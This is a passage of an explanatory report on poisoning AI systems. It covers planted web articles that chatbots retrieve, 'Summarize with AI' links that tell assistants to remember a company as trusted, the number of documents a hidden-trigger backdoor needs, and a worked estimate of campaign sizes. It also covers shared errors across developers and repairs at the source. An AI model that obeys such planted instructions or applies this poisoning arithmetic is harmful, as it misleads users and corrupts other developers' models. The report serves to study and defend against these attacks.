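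Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named any journalist. ChatGPT replaced Germain's fabrication with its own list of hypothetical champions, all well-known technology reporters. It mentioned Germain only after further questions, as the subject of a joke or a misleading story.

Germain also found commercial examples. Chatbots told users that a brand of cannabis gummies had no side effects. Their answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey, and about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts, came straight from press releases that promoted the firms the answers ranked highly.

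### A wristband on Chinese television

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) showed a similar test on its annual consumer-rights programme. According to Wilkowski, an industry insider used GEO software at the broadcaster's request to promote a non-existent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with impossible features. Anyone could buy the software on a Chinese shopping site.

The software generated more than ten fake articles, and two AI models then ranked the product highly. Caixin Global (2026) reports that this took days, while TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that chatbots began recommending the product within hours and describes the planted material as fake reviews, rankings and expert content. Either speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the material from the web rather than learning it in training.

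Chinese media and officials call the practice AI "poisoning". 数据猿 uses the term for malicious data at any stage, from training to the pages a chatbot looks up. The broadcast showed only that planted articles can reach a chatbot's answers through search. A state broadcaster arranged the demonstration for a campaign against the trade, and the demonstration does not show how often such attempts fail.

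Researchers who tried several topics had mixed results. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that they posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools tend to cite. Within a week, four tools that search the English-language web cited it. This is the best evidence that a single campaign can reach several products, though it did not change any model's weights. Most of the researchers' other topics failed, probably in part because they lacked the data void that surrounds an invented concept.

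In another experiment, researchers at Cornell Tech simulated planted text on community pages, where ordinary users can post, and tested three open-source research agents on them. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that the planted name appeared in 38% to 51% of the sessions in which an agent retrieved the page. If an agent found the page in one session out of ten, the name would appear in about 4% to 5% of all sessions. The agents were not commercial chatbots, which may treat such pages differently.

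### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft's security researchers found companies that target a user's assistant directly instead of relying on the text of web pages (Microsoft, 2026). Their "Summarize with AI" buttons open the assistant with a request already typed in. Along with asking for a summary, the request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants can store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations.

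Over 60 days the researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Their links targeted assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. The warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" is stronger than this evidence supports. The post also includes detection queries for security software that Microsoft sells.

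Each link also affects only one user's stored memories, and only if that user clicks it and the assistant complies. The user can later delete the entry. A planted page can influence everyone whose question leads the chatbot to it, without anyone clicking a link.

### What the companies and regulators have done

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google has said the most in public. On 15 May 2026 it added a sentence to its rules clarifying that its spam policies cover AI answers in search. PPC Land (2026) notes that this created no new rules. A spam update followed in June. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October Google extended its guidelines to another kind of spam in content that users post on other people's sites.

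Google now counts attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy bans showing text only to search engines, mass-producing pages that offer readers nothing, and buying old domains mainly to exploit their ranking. Buying old domains is close to the technique that Carlini and colleagues tested on image datasets, though here the buyer wants a higher search ranking.

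These rules still allow press-release sites to host other companies' releases, and releases supplied some of the misleading answers that Germain found. They apply only to Google's search results, so a chatbot that searches elsewhere may still find a page that Google removes. The rules are also hard to enforce when the text is on a forum where most posts are honest. Southern reports that the Cornell Tech researchers tried several defences for the agents, and that each had a drawback.

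Google also tries to persuade website owners that the trade is mostly unnecessary. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide that is meant to correct misconceptions about GEO and recommends valuable, unique content. *Google Just Published Its First Official Guide to AI Search Optimization*, by the consultancy Previsible, quotes the guide's statement that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn’t as helpful as it might seem", because Google's systems reward quality and filter spam.

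Germain's page and the invented concept show that such mentions sometimes work very well. Google may be right about the average attempt, though, since attempts on most topics in the October test failed. GEO firms profit when people believe the method works, while Google profits when people believe its answers are hard to manipulate.

*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports warnings from regulators and experts in China after the CCTV broadcast. The Ministry of State Security later published an article on the trade in which, according to 数据猿, it accused hostile foreign forces of using GEO to spread rumours.

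General advertising law already covers some of this conduct. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits paid promotion that poses as editorial content, and a 2024 rule of the US Federal Trade Commission bans fake reviews, including those written by language models. A fake review breaks the US rule whether a person or a chatbot reads it. Disclosure is harder to preserve, because a chatbot may repeat a claim from an article without the advertising label that the seller included as the law requires.

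### From search results into later models

Crawlers can still collect a seller's page for training after a search engine has demoted it. Some promotional text has reached a model this way, since Llama memorised a broadcaster's press release. Nobody appears to have traced a GEO campaign into a finished training corpus.

A campaign of ten articles, like the CCTV test, would probably have no effect on a trained model. About 5% of ordinary pages would pass Olmo 3's filters, so on average half an article would survive. At 1,000 tokens an article, a seller would have to publish around 10,000 articles to match the smallest amount of planted text that shifted a brand preference in Graf and colleagues' small models. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the seller would need more than a million if the effect depends on the share of planted text. A product with an invented name might need far fewer.

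Sellers have a reason to want their brands in a model's weights. Rijo (2026), in *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often*, describes an analysis of the searches ChatGPT runs while preparing an answer. In 21 of 27 cases, its first search contained brand names that the user had not typed. Those brands appeared in the final answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. ChatGPT cited 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved.

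ChatGPT chose the names before it had any search results, so it had probably learned them in training. The sample is small, and a brand famous enough for the model to have learned may also deserve the recommendation. Still, if the pattern holds, a company that pays only to appear in search results is competing for a small part of the answer. Established brands have the advantage because many people have already written about them, and a new seller could try to catch up by publishing in bulk.

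Like bixonimania, the Apollo-9 has a distinctive name that researchers could look for in crawls and new models, though they would have to allow for the many news reports that call it a fake.

### When rival sellers cancel out

Sellers, unlike propagandists, compete with one another. Aggarwal and colleagues tested what happens when the owners of all five pages make the same change. The table shows how much each page's visibility changed, by its rank in Google's results.

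| Change made to all five pages | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources | −30.3% | +2.5% | +20.4% | +15.5% | +115.1% |
| Add quotations | −22.9% | −7.0% | +3.5% | +25.1% | +99.7% |
| Add statistics | −20.6% | −3.9% | +8.1% | +10.0% | +97.9% |
| Make the prose more fluent | −2.0% | +5.2% | +3.6% | −4.4% | +2.2% |

The pages share a fixed 100 points of visibility, so they cannot all gain. The gains from better prose nearly cancelled out, but citations, quotations and statistics shifted visibility from the top result to the bottom one. The researchers welcome this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large ones. The same shift would also help a dishonest site that deserved to rank fifth.

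However, the Apollo-9 ranked highly despite competition from the many real companies that sell fitness trackers. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), an interview with Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University, describes a similar case in which ChatGPT recommended an invented deodorant over real products. Rivals' efforts cancel out only if they use the same methods at the same time, and established companies may not have started using them. When a product has only one seller, such as a clinic offering an unusual treatment, nobody else has a commercial reason to counter the seller's claims.

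Rival companies can also benefit from the same false claim. Every maker of cannabis gummies promotes its own brand, but all of them benefit if chatbots say that gummies have no side effects. Their competing pages would therefore reinforce that false claim.

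## Whether one campaign could put the same flaw in every developer's model

A false claim about cannabis gummies can appear in several companies' chatbots at once because the chatbots all search the same web. Putting one flaw into every developer's trained model is harder, because each developer has to collect the planted text, its filters have to let the text through, and the effect has to survive its post-training.

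### Ten cases side by side

The table follows the order of the preceding sections. "Simulated" means researchers worked on their own copies or models. "Observed" means text on the open web reached an archive, a corpus or a chatbot.

| Case | What developers share | Did the text get in? | Did a model change? | Developers affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image lists | Lists of web addresses | Could have entered over 800 downloads | Yes, one trained by the researchers | None known | Simulated; the downloads were real |
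| Wikipedia edits before a dump | A dated copy of Wikipedia | Estimate: at least 6.5% of timed edits | Not tested | None known | Simulated from edit records |
| Comments on ordinary websites | Common Crawl, one open filter | Estimate: 0.13% of attempts | Yes, but little remained after fine-tuning | None known | Simulated |
| Crawler traps and poisoned code | Common Crawl, open filters | 564 documents in the archive, one found in FineWeb | Not tested | None known | Observed |
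| Hidden triggers | Nothing; researchers added the text | Not tested | Yes, with 250 documents | None known | Simulated |
| False beliefs and dispositions | Nothing; researchers added the text | Not tested | Yes, at larger doses | None known | Simulated |
| Pravda in chatbot answers | Search results | Yes, into answers | Not shown | Seven of ten chatbots cited it | Observed |
| Propaganda in Common Crawl | Common Crawl | About 40,000 English Pravda pages | An RT article and Chinese state phrases, memorised | Meta for RT; six for the phrases | Observed |
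| An invented disease | Search results, lack of reliable text | Yes, into answers | Not shown | Chatbots from three companies | Observed |
| Commercial content | Search results | Yes, into answers | Not shown | Google and OpenAI in the hot-dog test | Observed |

When rival companies' chatbots repeated the same planted claim, the dates or citations usually suggested that they had found it through a web search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports a similar success by opponents of AI. The Reddit group r/poison, which started in January 2026 and has 46,000 followers, once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This affected only one product, and the claim was easy to correct.

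The Chinese state phrases, which models from six developers had memorised, are the closest example here of a shared change in trained models. But the phrases came from a national press that reprints official text, and no campaign described here has placed nearly as much text in an archive.

### How large a campaign would have to be

Suppose a campaign publishes *N* pages, and each has an inclusion probability *p* at a given developer. On average, *N* × *p* pages end up in that developer's corpus. If the flaw takes *T* documents to plant, the campaign reaches the threshold at every developer for whom

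*p ≥ T / N*

With a million pages and a threshold of 250 documents, *T / N* is 0.025%. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion probability for comments that is about five times as high, so around 1,300 documents would get through. A filter ten times stricter would let through about 130, which is between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that worked in the trigger experiment by Souly and colleagues.

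| Inclusion probability | Documents from 1 million pages | Pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 1,300 | 190,000 |
| 0.013% | 130 | 1.9 million |
| 0.0013% | 13 | 19 million |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

An attacker who wants to reach every developer has to plan for the one with the strictest filters. Pipelines can differ by much more than a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues found that one open pipeline let through about 500 times as much Poison Fountain text as another. If a developer rejects a kind of text completely, for example by removing all comments, adding more of it doesn't help.

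Developers' filters may also miss the same poisoned data. Suppose a campaign has a 50% chance of getting past each of six developers' filters. Its chance of getting past all six is about 1.6% (0.5⁶) if the filters fail independently, but 50% if all six developers use the same filter.

These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine an inclusion probability for short comments with a threshold for much longer documents that researchers added directly to the training data. The threshold may also differ for other behaviours and in the largest commercial models.

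The calculation suits hidden triggers better than false beliefs, which have to compete with true text. For beliefs, a strict filter may not help. In the earlier example of 20 false and ten true Latvian pages about an event, a developer who keeps half of everything gets ten false pages and five true ones, and a developer who keeps a tenth gets two and one. Two thirds of the pages are false in both corpora, though two false pages may be too few for the model to learn anything from, which would be some protection. A filter lowers the proportion of false pages only if it rejects them more often than true ones, and the open filters that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor at this.

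### What makes developers' models differ

Leading developers use their own private filters. DFRLab expects the next generation of openly released models to be the most exposed, because smaller developers rely more on public crawls and are less likely to check the data rigorously. A campaign might therefore affect many small developers' models without affecting the best-known ones.

Different cut-off dates also protect some models, but only for a time. A page published in 2026 cannot have influenced Olmo 3, whose web data ends in 2024. But developers keep using old crawls, as the Olmo team did with 104 of them, so a page archived this year may be used to train models years from now. One campaign could therefore reach different developers at different times.

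Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, though most planted claims survived the rewriting in Graf and colleagues' tests. If several developers used the same model for rewriting, its mistakes would become another shared source of error.

Post-training differs between developers, and it weakened the brand preferences planted by Graf and colleagues much more than the agent backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the developer's model design, data mixture or conversation format, so they did not tailor the poisoned text to a particular developer. This makes it more plausible that the attack could threaten several developers at once. But they tested it only on models with the same design, trained on the same corpus, and not on models from several developers.

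### A misprint that two developers' models learned

The best evidence that one upstream error can reach rival developers' trained models comes from an accident, not a campaign. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" refers to no real laboratory technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to the scanning of two papers from the 1950s. The software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

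The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase. In one test of its successor, GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase, but two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not.

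Based on what is known of the models' training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely route. That is plausible but not certain, because the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 might not come from their data alone. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger, and larger models memorise more.

Snoswell and colleagues name only four papers from before GPT-3's release in 2020 that contain the phrase, though each may have had many copies. If so few sources were enough, it is probably because the surrounding sentences occur almost nowhere else, so the test worked like a trigger.

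A model that continues a misprinted page with the misprint is also reciting correctly, as Llama did with the RT article. It would be worse if the model offered the misprinted phrase to a scientist who had never seen the page. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested to Retraction Watch (2025) that an AI model had learned the phrase and put it into generated text, which the same network of Iranian authors had then copied into other papers. This is a guess, but an error could spread by itself in this way if a model repeats it, authors publish the result, and crawlers collect their papers for the next model.

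### Crimea on the map

Ivan Dobrovolsky, a Ukrainian software engineer in Silicon Valley, reports a second error in *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion article for the Kyiv Independent. He writes that three developers' chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all produced interactive maps of Europe that showed Crimea, which Russia occupied in 2014, as Russian. He blames Natural Earth, a free collection of map data that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign state.

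This error may not be in the models' weights. When a chatbot writes a program that draws a map, the program usually loads the borders from a ready-made file. The models have probably learned from many examples to use packages that carry Natural Earth's data, so their maps would be identical even if the models described Crimea's status correctly in words. According to Dobrovolsky, people download the four most popular of these packages more than 20 million times a week.

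He also searched the C4 corpus and found 34.1 million documents that mention Crimea. About 2.6% of them tied it to a Russian address, and most of those came from everyday sites such as hotels, universities and weather services. He doesn't say how many tied it to a Ukrainian address, so the figure doesn't show what a model would learn from the whole collection. Results for the written answers of the 16 models he studied would help to separate the two explanations, but his article gives none.

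The map data does not appear to be the work of a propaganda campaign. Dobrovolsky links to Natural Earth's own policy of drawing borders "de facto", meaning by who controls the territory, although Lautman states in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* that none of this happened by accident. The same policy had already caused trouble in ordinary software. In *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset*, zverok (2024) recounts that the makers of Superset, an open-source charting program, had unintentionally shown Crimea as Russian. They corrected their program in its next release, but Natural Earth has kept the same border since 2017, and so has every program that copies it unchanged.

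### How often rival models make the same mistake

Researchers have also measured shared errors that nobody planted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to agree more in their mistakes. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two, so models sold under different names may have more in common than their users can tell.

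*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a smaller comparison on 46 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one of Anthropic's Claude models both got 15 wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten of those, when chance would produce about 31% agreement. Both models were confident in these answers. But the official answer to one question may be wrong, since every model tested chose the same alternative.

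The figures are higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. Some of this correlation arises because the error is calculated as the forecast minus the outcome. Three forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because they all face the same outcomes.

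In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. A standard formula turns a correlation *r* among *n* models into the number of independent models that would be equally useful when averaged:

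*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

For 30 models and a correlation of 0.59, the result is about 1.65. At that correlation, adding models cannot raise it above 1/0.59, or about 1.7. Similar training text, hard questions, or mistakes in the answer key could explain the correlation.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a clearer case of shared ignorance. Researchers asked four models about ten features of 300 writing systems, at most 3,000 items in all, and found 172 that all four got wrong. If the models had erred independently and all items were equally hard, each model would have had to be wrong nearly half the time to produce that many shared errors. More likely, some scripts are so poorly documented online that every developer's model guesses the same way.

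Different developers' models do not always share many of their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded other systems' work, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, tended to treat optional conditions in programming tasks as requirements. Models that share a web archive can still differ greatly in judgement, which probably depends more on post-training.

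### Why comparing models misses a shared flaw

A second model is useful because it makes different mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four developers answer each question separately and took the most common answer. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked the right answer from a fixed set of candidate solutions 17 times, compared with 11 for repeated attempts by one model. The models' wrong answers varied, so the right answer could win the vote.

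The method has a limit that Liu calls the shared-error floor, the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. Written simply:

*floor = chance that all M models are wrong × s^M*

Here *s* is the chance that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it gets a question wrong. The floor was zero on that competition but 3%, or about six of 198, on the graduate science questions. A vote among the same models cannot reveal these errors, because the models don't disagree on them.

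A planted flaw would raise both parts of the formula for the questions it affects. Suppose four models each get a quarter of these questions wrong, independently, and a model that errs gives the most common wrong answer half the time. All four would then give that answer to about 0.02% of the questions. If a campaign had taught all four the same falsehood on that quarter of the questions, they would agree on it for 25% of the questions, and a user who consulted all four would feel sure it was true.

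Two methods for measuring or correcting shared errors need questions with known answers, so they would not test a planted claim that nobody has noticed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement among AI judges whose errors are correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures common-mode failure as the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong.

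Comparing the models' internals can also miss a shared flaw. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces a way to search two developers' models for internal features that only one of them has. The method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives in Alibaba's Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. If both models had absorbed the same propaganda, they would share the feature for it, as they share features for grammar and arithmetic, and a search for differences would miss it.

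Software engineers know that when the same misunderstanding shapes a program and its tests, the tests pass despite the error. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies this to AI agents that write software and warns that a second copy of the same model may share part of the first copy's error even if it never sees the first copy's work.

To be useful, a comparison must include a model that lacks the flaw or a source that isn't a language model. Snoswell and colleagues could estimate when the nonsense phrase entered training data because GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it. Old models and models trained on unusual corpora are therefore worth keeping as controls, even when they are too weak for other uses. For facts, checking a primary source or a maintained database is better than asking another chatbot.

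### Repairs at the source

A developer that corrects its own model protects only its own users, as the Superset correction helped only Superset's. A correction in Natural Earth would reach every program that takes the new data, and the maps that chatbots' programs draw would change without any retraining. A correction to an archive or a published dataset would likewise reach every developer that downloads it again.

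Some groups already check or clean shared data that many developers use. LAION removed links to suspected abuse images from its public list, and the maintainers of six image datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues alerted them. CheckFirst publishes data on the Pravda network, which DFRLab used to look for the network's pages in Common Crawl. DFRLab wants similar audits of important archives so that developers can remove harmful material before training on it. The Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of sites tied to hostile states, but presents it only as a possible solution.

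Reporting is further along. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has an entry that gathers the press reports about the nonsense phrase. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor, with an entry on bixonimania titled *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). All developers can learn from such entries what to test for, but the entries remove nothing from a corpus. They also cover only errors that somebody has noticed. Snoswell and colleagues point out the same limit in the Problematic Paper Screener, an automatic tool that now flags the phrase in scientific papers.

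Some sources are hard to correct. Dobrovolsky found 161 scholarly articles whose affiliations place Crimea in Russia in Crossref, the main registry of academic publications, which he says has no way to correct such records in bulk. Corrections also don't reach copies that developers have already saved, or models they have already trained. Filtering out articles by keyword would remove those that explain the mistake along with those that repeat it.

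A shared exclusion list can also spread a mistake. If every developer used the same list, a reliable local newspaper added by accident would disappear from every model's next training run, and comparing the models would not reveal the loss. Developers could reduce this risk by using a list that has a published reason for each entry, and checking each entry before excluding the source.
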